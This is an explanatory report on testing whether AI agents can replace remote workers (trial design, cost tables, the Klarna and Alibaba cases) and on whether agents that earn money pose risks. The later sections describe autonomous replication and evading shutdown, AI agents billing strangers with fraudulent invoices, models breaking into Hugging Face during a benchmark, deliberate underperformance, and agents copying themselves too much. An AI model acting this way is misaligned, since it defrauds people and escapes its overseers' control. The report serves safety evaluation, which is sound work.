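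Some losses appear even later. *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied calls to people who were behind on consumer loans and found AI callers substantially less effective than human ones. Handing the calls to people after six days closed much of the gap. But a year later, borrowers whom the AI had called first had repaid 1 percent less of the original late payment than those called only by people. They were also more likely to miss later payments.

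### What to count

The organisers should publish the outcomes before anyone starts work, so that nobody can pick a flattering one afterwards.

| Outcome | How to count it | What this prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted work | Share of all the job's tasks that the manager accepts on time | An agent scoring well by skipping hard tasks |
| Serious errors | Any error that costs over $1,000 or breaks the law | One disaster vanishing into a good average |
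| Colleagues' time | Minutes that anyone spends explaining, checking or repairing | The agent getting credit for other people's repairs |
| Work left undone | Weekly questions to colleagues, and the previous employee's list of duties | Forgotten duties going unnoticed |

Work that an agent leaves undone is the easiest to miss. Maria, the accounts clerk from earlier, phones a supplier when a change of bank details looks odd. If an agent in her job doesn't make that call, the manager has no work to reject. The organisers could track colleagues' time with a log like the one for the gadget shop.

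Serious errors are hard to measure because they are rare. If an agent completes 1,950 tasks without one, it could still make a serious error in about one of every 650 tasks, since an agent with that error rate would have a 5 percent chance of making none in 1,950.

A manager who approves everything is another problem, because any two workers will then look equally good. Drug researchers can sometimes guard against a similar problem by adding a third group that gets a placebo. The organisers could likewise give some jobs to a weak, older model. If managers accept its work as often as everyone else's, their acceptance is very poor evidence that the work is good.

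### Whether the manager should know

A manager who knows that a new hire is an AI might judge it more harshly or make excuses for it. The test could avoid this by not telling the manager, just as doctors in drug trials often don't know which patients got the new drug. The agent would then need an invented past and a face for video calls. It would also have to delay its replies, because no person can read a 40-page contract in 12 seconds, and the delay would hide a speed advantage that the employer might pay for.

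Companies have hidden an AI's identity in short phone calls. *Artificial Intelligence, Emotional Labor, and Service Operations* describes two randomised experiments at a loan-collection company that used AI agents without disclosing that they were AI. When the emotion in the agent's voice suited the situation, the AI outperformed human collectors by 49 to 94 percent. Choi and colleagues found the opposite in the same line of work, so a result for one calling system may not hold for another.

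Deceiving colleagues for six months is much worse than deceiving someone during one phone call. Colleagues might tell the new hire about an illness or a quarrel with the boss, and they can't take it back when they learn that a company's servers have stored it. Managers could agree beforehand not to be told who the AI is, as patients in blinded trials agree not to be told which treatment they get. But colleagues and customers would have to agree too, and many would then spend the first week trying to work out who the AI was.

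It is more practical to tell the manager which worker is the AI but not tell the graders. The organisers would copy a sample of the work, remove names and times, and have people in the same trade judge it, much as OpenAI did for GDPval. This doesn't work for phone calls or contributions to meetings. Outsiders would also read company documents, and the agent may send customers' details to whoever runs the model. The human hires would have to agree to six months of close recording, and might reasonably want extra pay for it.

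### How many jobs the trial needs

The organisers of a trial choose a non-inferiority margin, which is how much worse than a person the agent may be and still count as an adequate replacement. They need a margin because some uncertainty always remains, so no trial can prove that an agent is exactly as good as a person. Suppose managers accept 90 percent of human work and the margin is five percentage points. The first four rows of the table use the standard formula from Sealed Envelope's *Power (sample size) calculators*.

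| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Variation per task, both arms together | 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 | 0.18 |
| Protection against luck | (1.96 + 0.84)² | 7.85 |
| Margin, squared | 0.05² | 0.0025 |
| Tasks per arm, if independent | 0.18 × 7.85 ÷ 0.0025 | about 565 |
| Adjustment for tasks that share a job | 1 + 49 × 0.05 | 3.45 |
| Tasks per arm, at 50 per job | 565 × 3.45 | about 1,950 |
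| Jobs per arm | 1,950 ÷ 50 | 39 |

The variation comes from multiplying the chance that a manager accepts a task by the chance that the manager rejects it. It is largest when both chances are 50 percent, because the results are then hardest to predict.

The 1.96 and 0.84 come from the bell curve. With 1.96, an agent that is really five points worse than people has a 2.5 percent chance of passing by luck. With 0.84, an agent exactly as good as people has an 80 percent chance of passing, which statisticians call 80 percent power. The 80 percent is a convention that treats a false success as about four times as serious as a missed one, according to Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026) in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*. Organisers who disagree with that weighting can choose another figure.

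The adjustment is necessary because tasks in the same job have a lot in common. If a strict manager rejects ten of an agent's reports for the same reason, those rejections provide less evidence than ten independent failures would. The within-job correlation measures this similarity, from 0 for unrelated tasks to 1 for tasks that always succeed or fail together. With 50 tasks per job, each task shares its job with 49 others, so a correlation of 0.05 multiplies the number of tasks needed by 1 + (49 × 0.05), or 3.45.

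Nobody knows the correlation for remote jobs. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* reports that most values in practice lie between 0 and 0.20. At 0.20, each arm would need about 122 jobs, instead of 39 at 0.05. Grading more tasks in each job wouldn't help much. At a correlation of 0.05, the trial would need 31 jobs per arm with 200 tasks per job, and at least 28 even with unlimited tasks.

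The choice of margin also matters. *A review of UK publicly funded non-inferiority trials* found a median margin of eight percentage points among trials that compared proportions, and with that margin this trial would need only 16 jobs per arm. But even a drop in acceptance from 90 to 85 percent increases rejections by half, which a manager would certainly notice.

When the trial ends, the organisers calculate the difference in acceptance rates between the arms and a 95 percent interval around it. The agent passes if the whole interval is above minus five points. With 39 jobs per arm, the interval extends about 3.6 points each way. If managers accept 90 percent of human work and 89 percent of the agents', the interval runs from about −4.6 to +2.6, and the agent passes. At 88 percent it fails because the interval extends below minus five, though this doesn't show that it is unacceptably worse.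 An agent that really is two points worse would pass only about a third of the time, so its developer would want a bigger trial.

Testers should also compare later models with people, not with the last model that passed. Schumi and Wittes describe how a series of drugs can all pass even though each is slightly worse than the one before. If three models in a row each had an acceptance rate five points below the previous one, the rate would fall from 90 to 75 percent, even though no model fell short of its predecessor by more than the margin.

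### What the agent is worth

An agent can meet the quality standard and still not be worth using. Its net value to the employer is the value of the accepted work minus the cost of the model, the cost of supervision (hours times the supervisor's wage), and the expected damage from errors. The table uses invented figures for 400 invoices a month. Each accepted invoice is worth $8, and the supervisor costs $40 an hour and also redoes the rejected invoices.

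| Per month | AI agent | Part-time clerk |
|---|---|---|
| 360 accepted invoices | $2,880 | $2,880 |
| Model cost, or pay | −$300 | −$2,200 |
| Supervision (30 hours, or 5) | −$1,200 | −$200 |
| Expected damage | −$184 | −$46 |
| Net value | $1,196 | $434 |

The expected damage is the cost of an error times its probability. Here the agent has a 1 percent chance each month of sending $18,400 to a thief, and the clerk has a 0.25 percent chance.

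The agent is the better choice in this example, but the result depends mostly on how much supervision it needs. At 49 hours of supervision a month, the agent is worth no more than the clerk, and at 60 hours it loses the company $4. Even a free model would be a poor deal at 60 hours, because the $300 saved would raise the net value to only $296.

An agent can do 90 percent of the tasks without replacing anyone. Suppose four people answer 1,000 customer chats a week. Of these, 900 are simple requests that take a person three minutes each, and 100 are disputes that take an hour each.

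| Work for the four people | Hours before | Hours after |
|---|---|---|
| 900 simple chats at 3 minutes | 45 | 0 |
| 100 disputes at 1 hour | 100 | 100 |
| Checking the agent's chats at 1 minute | 0 | 15 |
| Repairing 45 chats the agent got wrong, at 40 minutes | 0 | 30 |
| Total | 145 | 145 |

The company could truthfully announce that AI handles 90 percent of its chats, even though all four people would be as busy as before. Their week would also be worse, because the agent has taken the easy part. A more accurate agent would save them time, but even a perfect one that needed no checking would save only 45 hours, or 31 percent of the work.

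A company can also keep people on by changing what they do. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Layoffs Backfire*, a chatbot took over about 47 percent of customer enquiries at Ingka Group, which runs most IKEA stores. Instead of cutting around 8,500 jobs, the company retrained many of the employees as interior design advisers.

### Klarna's 700 agents

The most famous claim that AI has replaced employees comes from Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers buy now and pay later. In February 2024, Klarna announced that its new assistant, built with OpenAI, was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. OpenAI published the figures for the first month. The assistant held 2.3 million conversations, two-thirds of Klarna's customer service chats. Customers were as satisfied with the assistant as with human agents, and they solved their problems in under two minutes instead of 11. Repeat inquiries fell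 by 25 percent. Klarna expected the assistant to add $40 million to its profit that year.

Klarna's figure of 700 people is hard to reconcile with the other numbers. Dividing 2.3 million chats among 700 people gives each about 3,300 a month. Someone working 160 hours a month would have just under three minutes per chat, not 11. Human agents may have handled several chats at once, or Klarna may not have counted every chat as work saved.

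The satisfaction scores don't show that the assistant did the same work as well as a person either. Gergely Orosz, who writes about software engineering, tried it that week. According to IBTimes UK's *This £5.5B Start-Up Laid Off 700 Employees 2 Years Ago*, he found that it recited help documents and quickly passed him on to a person, acting "basically as a filter". An assistant that answers the simple questions and passes angry customers to human agents can match the agents' score while being much worse at the job. A fair comparison would have assigned customers at random to the assistant or a person.

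The headline on that article also suggests a connection with 700 people Klarna laid off in 2022. Klarna's press office told Entrepreneur there was none, and the layoffs came before the assistant existed.

In May 2025, chief executive Sebastian Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that Klarna had given too much weight to cost and that the result was "lower quality". He had earlier claimed that AI could already do every human job. The new hiring was tiny, though many people took the change as proof that the replacement had failed. *Шведська фінтех-компанія Klarna заявляла, що ШІ замінить службу підтримки*, a Ukrainian report by Mezha.Media based on the Bloomberg interview, says the pilot had two agents, who logged in remotely when needed. Klarna planned to recruit students and people in rural areas for more of these jobs. It told Fortune (2025) that it still wasn't replacing other employees who left,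 and that it was "very much still" putting AI first.

Klarna had never stopped using people for customer service, so it didn't return to them after May 2025. PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* reports that Siemiatkowski hoped the new arrangement would eventually replace the "few thousand human agents" Klarna hired through other companies. Those agents had already worked alongside the AI assistant before May 2025.

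Klarna's own staff fell from about 7,000 in 2022 to about 3,000 by early 2026, and Siemiatkowski expected fewer than 2,000 by 2030, according to Entrepreneur's *This Fintech Giant Plans to Cut One-Third of Roles By 2030*. He credits AI, which he says lets the company "do much more with less". But part of the fall came from the 2022 layoffs, and the rest from a hiring freeze that would have reduced staff with or without AI, since about a fifth of employees leave each year. These totals also don't seem to include the outsourced agents, so we can't tell from them how many customer service jobs AI replaced.

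Klarna's experience lacks most of what a trial needs. There was no control group of similar customers or departments that went on without the assistant. The company changed its hiring policy and its technology during the same years, so the duties weren't stable. Nearly all the figures come from Klarna, which was preparing to sell shares, or from OpenAI, which sells the model. Klarna probably saved a lot of human work, but nobody outside the company can tell how much.

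### Experiments with a control group

Two better-documented cases did assign people at random. For *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) worked with a recruitment company that fills entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. Applicants spoke to either a human recruiter or a voice agent that said at the start it was an AI, and some could choose between the two. A human recruiter then reviewed the interview and a written test and decided whether to make an offer. According to *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), the company received 70,884 applications, of which 67,056 entered the experiment.

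The AI did better than the company's own recruiters had predicted. Of the applicants assigned to the AI, 9.73 percent got an offer, compared with 8.7 percent of those assigned to human interviewers. Applicants in the AI group were also 17 percent more likely to be hired and still employed a month later. As in any fair trial, these results include the failures. In 5 percent of the AI interviews the applicant refused to talk to a machine, and in 7 percent the system had technical trouble. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026), a revised version of the paper, found no drop in the productivity of the people hired.

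The experiment also shows why a test should measure colleagues' time. The AI interviewed successful applicants sooner, typically within eight hours instead of 12. But recruiters then took a median of 6.7 days to decide, compared with 2.6 days after interviews they held themselves. The whole process took 22 days instead of 19.

The AI was not always cheaper, either. Jabarian and Henkel estimate that a human interview costs about $2.48 at local wages and an AI interview between $1.30 and $3.03, plus $10,000 to set up the system. At the lowest AI price, the company would recover the set-up cost after 8,475 interviews, and at the highest it never would. Where a human interview costs $6.37, the company would recover it after fewer than 2,000 interviews at the lowest AI price. These estimates cover only the interview, not any extra hours of reviewing.

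This is strong evidence about interviewing, which is one stage of a recruiter's job. Human recruiters still judged the applicants, and they didn't do so blind, since they compared the AI's interviews with their own. The company supplied the data but had no role in the analysis, and Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post there after the study ended. Even so, the figures are far more independent than Klarna's.

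Alibaba, the Chinese shopping company, came closer to testing daily work. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) describes an experiment with 647 customer service workers and 680,676 chats. For 17 days in August 2024, 345 of the workers handled all their chats themselves. The other 302 supervised an AI agent on the chats it could handle and answered the rest. The duties were well defined and the control group was large. But because every job still had a person in it, the experiment can show only whether workers do better with an agent, not whether the agent could replace them. Alibaba gave the agent to everyone the day after the experiment ended, which left no control group for measuring later effects.

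### A question that could be settled

Forecasters have tried to define a drop-in worker more quickly, by writing questions that people can bet on. Manifold's *Will we develop Leopold's 'drop-in remote AI workers' by end of 2027?* resolves to yes if it is publicly known by 24 December 2027 that a company has built roughly what Aschenbrenner described, even if only for its own use. Aschenbrenner's judgment is final, but if he gives none, the question's author decides. In December 2024, the market probability was 61 percent.

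Traders soon noticed the gaps. One asked whether an AI software engineer would be enough or whether the AI had to be general. Another asked whether a demonstration would count, or whether the AI had to be available to rent, or even had to have replaced half of all knowledge workers. A third pointed out that Aschenbrenner has some incentive to confirm his own prediction. One trader who expected a yes said he would lower his estimate from about 60 percent to about 50 if someone else were the judge.

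Manifold's *Will AI automate all remote jobs* is at the other extreme. It resolves yes only if, by 1 January 2027, AI has fully automated every remote job that doesn't legally need a human, with the systems on sale and in use at scale. Traders gave that a 6 percent chance in May 2025. The wording leaves less to the judge's discretion, but a single remote proofreading job still done by a person would make the answer no, even if AI had taken over most other remote work.

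Manifold's question *In what year will Remote Labor Index automation rate reaches 80%?* is the easiest to settle, because anyone can look up the score on the official leaderboard. But the score measures finished freelance projects, so an agent could reach 80 percent without ever working under a manager.

A question based on the trial could avoid these problems. It would resolve to yes if, by a given date, an agent that any employer can buy had passed a trial registered in advance, with at least 39 randomly drawn remote jobs in each arm and six months of work. Graders who didn't know whose work they were reading would decide whether to accept it, and in the last two months the agents' acceptance rate would have to be within five points of the human hires' by the 95 percent interval. The agents' serious errors could cost no more in total than the human hires' errors, and the agents' net value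 to employers, after supervision, would have to be at least as high as the human hires'. The question should also specify who checks the figures. If nobody runs such a trial by the deadline, the organisers should cancel the question instead of resolving it to no, because the lack of a trial isn't evidence about what the agents can do.

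## Is an AI that can earn its own money dangerous?

An agent normally stops when people stop paying for the computers it runs on. Safety researchers list money-making among the dangerous abilities because an agent with an income could pay for those computers itself. It could also run copies of itself on rented computers and use the copies' earnings to rent more. If those computers had no owner, nobody could switch them all off.

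Profit alone doesn't make an AI dangerous. Even if Luna's boutique had made money, Luna would still have run on a model that Anthropic can withdraw, through an account that Andon Labs controls. Income becomes dangerous when the agent can also get computers and keep running on them without human support, an ability researchers call autonomous replication.

### Surviving on a rented server

ARC Evals, the research group now called METR, ran early tests of whether an AI could keep itself running on a cloud server (a computer rented over the internet), get money and computing power, and use them to make more copies of itself. The researchers ran a model in a loop and checked each action before it took effect. They carried out the safe, legal actions and simulated the rest. For example, if the model emailed a stranger, a researcher received the email and replied as the stranger.

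Even the best public models of the time failed at fairly basic steps. ARC Evals thought such a failure could serve as a safety argument, because a model that can't replicate is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and researchers can test whether a model can replicate. Once a model could replicate, its developer would need another argument, such as security good enough to prevent theft of the model. In *More information about the dangerous capability evaluations we did*, Barnes similarly described the tests of GPT-4 and Claude as a search for the ability to gain resources autonomously and evade human oversight.

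In July 2023 the group added adaptation, the ability to handle problems the AI hasn't met before, to the definition. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) reports on 12 tasks built to test the necessary skills. Adaptation matters for income because an agent that loses its seller account has to find another way to earn. Anthropic's version of the idea put more weight on hacking and deceiving people.

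METR returned to the subject in 2024 with its "rogue replication" threat model. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) describes this model as treating agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct class of threat. The worry is a population of agents, because closing one account or seizing one server would leave the others running.

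One reason such a population could fail is that it needs a copy of a model's weights, and the leading companies keep theirs on their own servers. An agent that pays a company for access to a model can copy its own instructions and notes, but the company can close its account. Agents could avoid this problem by using models with publicly available weights, though these are usually weaker than the best models.

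Large models are also expensive to run. A machine with eight H100s, a common AI chip, has 640 gigabytes of memory for the model. An agent whose weights take up 5 terabytes would need eight of these machines, which would cost about $3,070 a day at $2 an hour per chip. Many copies of the agent could share the machines and split the rent, but together they would have to pay all of it before they had much income. Somebody renting 64 chips is also easier to notice than somebody renting one.

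Rogue agents would also have to compete with lawful companies, which can run the same model with a bank account and a customer service address, and without having to hide. The agents would struggle to undercut these companies at honest work. Crime might suit them better, but it attracts the attention they need to avoid. Identity checks at banks are another barrier, unless a human accomplice helps. Together, these obstacles make sustaining a population of rogue agents much harder than running one profitable shop, though not impossible.

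### What evaluators measure now

The best-known test of these skills is RepliBench, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). It has 20 groups of tasks covering how a model might obtain money and computing power, get hold of its weights, install itself on new computers and stay there. Some tasks are simplified versions of buying computing power or passing a financial service's identity checks.

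AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of the 20. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time, while two models exceeded 60 percent by the summer of 2025. The models did best at obtaining money and computing, and worse at installing themselves and keeping their access. These results suggest that money wasn't the main obstacle, which is surprising given the real businesses that made nothing. The likely explanation is that the simplified tasks leave out the hardest part, finding a stranger who wants to buy something.

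An agent also has to complete the stages in order without being noticed. If it had a 60 percent chance of passing each of four stages, it would pass all four about 13 percent of the time. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* warns that even a perfect score wouldn't prove that a model could replicate in the real world or would try to.

Some scores also allow many attempts. Air and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding within ten tries in 15 of the 20 groups. If the tries are independent, a model needs only about a 7 percent chance on each to reach that. Ten tries are reasonable for writing a program that installs a model, but much less realistic at a bank, which may block an applicant after the first suspicious form.

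These results are more than a year old, and models have since become much better at long tasks. In newer work on the later stages, Air and colleagues, most of whom work at the research group Palisade, got models to break into deliberately weak test machines and leave working copies of themselves there. Some of those copies then did the same to other machines. Real companies usually have more defences, but the result makes it harder to assume that models are still as weak at installation as AISI found in 2025.

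A model that could replicate itself might not try to. AISI found no evidence of models attempting to replicate spontaneously. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) tested more than 20 agents under realistic workplace pressures and found that many posed a significant risk of copying themselves excessively. The two findings may be compatible, because an agent that starts too many copies to get through its employer's workload may not be trying to escape, though it could still run up a large bill.

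### The price of staying alive

Bottleneck Labs told seven agents to make money online. The agents used about $2,800 of model time in three days, or about $133 per agent per day, and had no genuine customers. To support itself, an agent like these would have to earn roughly that much each day after paying for everything else, such as advertising and refunds.

The table compares an agent that earns nothing with one that earns $20 a day before paying for computing. The $20 figure is hypothetical, and generous by the standards of that trial.

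| Price of computing | Cost per day | Result with no income | Result with $20 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the trial | $133 | −$133 | −$113 |
| A quarter of that | $33 | −$33 | −$13 |
| A tenth of that | $13 | −$13 | +$7 |
| Stolen | $0 | $0 | +$20 |

Cheaper models can make an unprofitable business self-supporting, but only if the agent has customers. If the price of using a model halves every year, it falls to a tenth of its starting level in a little over three years. Switching models can save nearly as much immediately. In the vending machine simulation, GPT-6 Sol earned almost as much as GPT-6 Astra for about an eighth of the computing fees.

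An agent that runs on stolen computers can survive without earning money, so a test of its business skills is a poor measure of how long it would last. It would still have to avoid detection, because the owners can wipe the machines.

An agent needs more money to copy itself than to keep running. Suppose the agent in the third row saves its $7 a day and starts a copy once it has enough for a month of computing, about $400, which takes 57 days. If every copy did equally well, one agent would become about 64 in a year. But copies selling the same service compete for the same customers. If those customers spend $300 a day in total, they can support about 22 agents at about $13 a day each, and fewer if competition pushes the price down.

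The $133 is a rough figure. Almost every agent in the trial was idle for most of its 72 hours, so one that worked constantly might cost much more. The figure also includes the model companies' charges. A rogue agent with its own copy of a model wouldn't pay those, but it would have to rent the chips.

Even so, the danger threshold is far below Suleyman's. At $133 a day, an agent needs about $48,500 a year to support itself. One that turned $100,000 into $150,000 over a year would fail his test by a wide margin but could pay for its own computing. Failing the test is therefore no evidence that an agent couldn't support itself.

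### Criminals, careless owners and agents with no owner

After its office shop experiment, Anthropic wrote that an economically productive, autonomous agent could be "a dual-use technology", meaning one that people can use for good or harm. It thought that criminals and other hostile groups might use such agents to finance their activities in the near term, and that more intelligent AIs might later have their own reasons to acquire resources without oversight.

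An agent needs the least ability to be dangerous when a criminal is using it, because the criminal can open the account, approve the awkward decisions and restart the agent when it breaks down. An agent that needs help five times a day would fail most tests of autonomy, yet it could be very useful to someone running a fraud. To assess this danger, the number of human interventions in a trial matters less than how much illegal work one person can now supervise. The criminal's involvement does at least give police a person to look for.

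A lawful owner can cause harm without intending any. Given a prompt that mentioned only making money, Qwen produced $12,350 in invoices for work nobody had ordered. An owner whose bank balance is rising may not ask where the money came from, especially if not asking is profitable. If an agent gains $10,000 by cheating and has a one-in-20 chance of being caught, a $50,000 fine costs the owner only $2,500 on average, so cheating is still profitable. To change that, the fine would have to exceed $200,000 or the chance of detection would have to rise. Records of the agent's actions make detection more likely if somebody independent reads them.

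Fines don't work on an agent with no owner, because there is nobody to fine. A court might seize its money if it could find the account, but the agent could carry on using stolen computing power. An ownerless agent is the least likely of these dangers at present, because it would have to overcome all the obstacles to replication by itself. It is also the hardest to reverse. Arresting a criminal usually ends the fraud, and an owner can shut down a shop, but a population of copies might survive the loss of most of its members.

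Evidence about one of these dangers can mislead people about another. The invoices show that an agent will cheat to make money, which makes them good evidence about the danger of careless owners. But they are weak evidence that an agent could survive without an owner, because Bottleneck Labs could cancel all the invoices and stop the run.

### How company rules treat the ability

AI companies publish safety frameworks listing the model abilities that should trigger stronger precautions. Autonomous replication has become less prominent in these frameworks even as models have become better at it. Air and colleagues trace the change at Anthropic, whose first policy listed replication as a trigger for ASL-3, a stricter level of safeguards. In 2024 the company reduced this to a "checkpoint" that didn't require ASL-3, and the 2026 version leaves replication out of the ASL-3 thresholds.

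OpenAI made a similar change in April 2025. Its *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists autonomous replication as a Research Category, an area that could pose a risk of severe harm but doesn't yet meet the company's criteria for a Tracked Category. The company said it was still developing threat models and tests for these areas. Air and colleagues point out that, as a result, replication no longer affects whether OpenAI can release a model.

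The argument for this is that replication takes fairly little skill. Most adults could rent a server and install a program on it with some help, and that ability doesn't make them a threat to civilisation. The damage a population of agents could do depends on its other abilities, such as hacking, and companies can set thresholds for those directly.

*OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on LessWrong, criticizes OpenAI for worrying about replication only when it comes with a particular accompanying risk. It argues that defending only against attacks one can describe in detail is doomed, especially for autonomy. That seems right about timing, because a company can usually withdraw a model after discovering an unexpected use for it, but it can't withdraw copies running on other people's machines. Replication therefore deserves some attention before anyone knows exactly what the copies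 would do.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has a related category, "loss of control", which includes being unable to shut a model down and autonomous conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. An agent could do such things while still working for its owner. Billing strangers for work they didn't order looks more like fraud, which the list doesn't name, although some laws treat getting money by deception as a form of theft.

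The frameworks came under more pressure in July 2026, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during testing. Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…* that experts thought the models may have crossed into one of OpenAI's own prohibited risk categories. In August, OpenAI was rewriting its framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The new concern was mainly hacking ability, but this also affects the break-even calculation because hacking is one way to get free computing.

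### Testing for something nobody wants to happen

A skeptic might be convinced by an agent that pays for its own computers for a year, moves to new ones when it loses the old, and never needs rescuing. A cautious person wants to know that such an agent is possible before one exists. Running the full test may create the agent the cautious person fears, but a skeptic could still doubt the result of a partial test.

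The July incident shows that a test can do real harm. OpenAI had told its models to do as well as possible on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skill, and had reduced their tendency to refuse such work. The models found a way online and broke into Hugging Face for data that might raise their score. In Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objects to calling the models "rogue", because they were pursuing a task that OpenAI had given them. That is a fair point about why they did it, but an agent given money and told to earn as much as possible could also do harm while pursuing its assigned task.

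Training a model in simulated businesses to pass a profit test is also a problem, because the model would keep the skill afterwards. Publishing full records, as Bottleneck Labs did, lets others check the results but gives developers more material to train on. Testers could instead show the records to independent reviewers and publish only a summary, though outsiders could then check less for themselves.

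The simplest precaution is to give the agent less money. At $133 a day, $100,000 would keep one agent running for about two years even if it earned nothing, or 25 agents for a month. A budget of $300 would last just over two days. Since an agent can support itself once it earns $133 a day, a small trial can test for the dangerous ability directly, without waiting for an agent to make $1 million. A small trial can't show whether the business would keep working at a larger scale, but safety researchers need to know that less than investors do.

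Testers can also run the trial in a closed market. Employees of one company could buy from the agent with a fixed allowance, or volunteers could play suppliers and customers for real but capped sums. Nobody outside would receive spam or a false invoice. But the customers have already agreed to take part, so the trial doesn't test whether the agent can find customers, which the agents in the open trials couldn't do. An agent could therefore succeed in a closed market without being able to earn a living outside it, though failure even there would give some reassurance.

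Component tests such as RepliBench go further by testing the dangerous steps separately. One trial checks whether the agent can sell something, and another checks whether it can install a model on a test machine, so no agent ever has both the money and the means to copy itself. These tests can give warning before an agent can complete every step in sequence. A skeptic can still object that passing separate tests doesn't prove an agent could combine the steps, and AISI's caveat supports that objection.

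The $100,000 test required five passes in 20 to rule out a lucky gambler, but in a safety test even one self-supporting run in 20 is worrying, because an agent that can copy itself can try 20 times. If each copy has a 5 percent chance of lasting, the chance that at least one of 20 independent copies lasts is 64 percent. The developer's incentive also reverses, since a high score is good advertising in a profit test but may delay a release in a safety test. The model itself might also underperform deliberately. AISI found that some models can do this when told to, though it found no sign of them doing it unprompted in more than 2,700 records of past tests.

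Finally, testers can decide in advance what will end a run. For a money-making agent, sensible triggers would be trying to open an account, rent computers outside the test, copy itself or spend more than its limit. The stop has to work without the agent's cooperation, whereas Tally says it obeys a file named STOP by choice. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes containing models in sandboxes during research and monitoring them closely once staff begin to use them. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) that training takes place without an internet connection, and that work halts automatically if monitoring detects that a model has got online. It also reports that, for research work, OpenAI can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

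Thirty-five seconds is fast for a person watching a screen, but an agent paying in stablecoins could finish several purchases in that time, and stopping the model wouldn't bring the money back. A spending limit enforced by the card company would help more, because it blocks the payment before it goes through. Cutting off the agent's internet access is safer still, but the agent would then have no real customers, so the test couldn't provide the demonstration the skeptic is waiting for.
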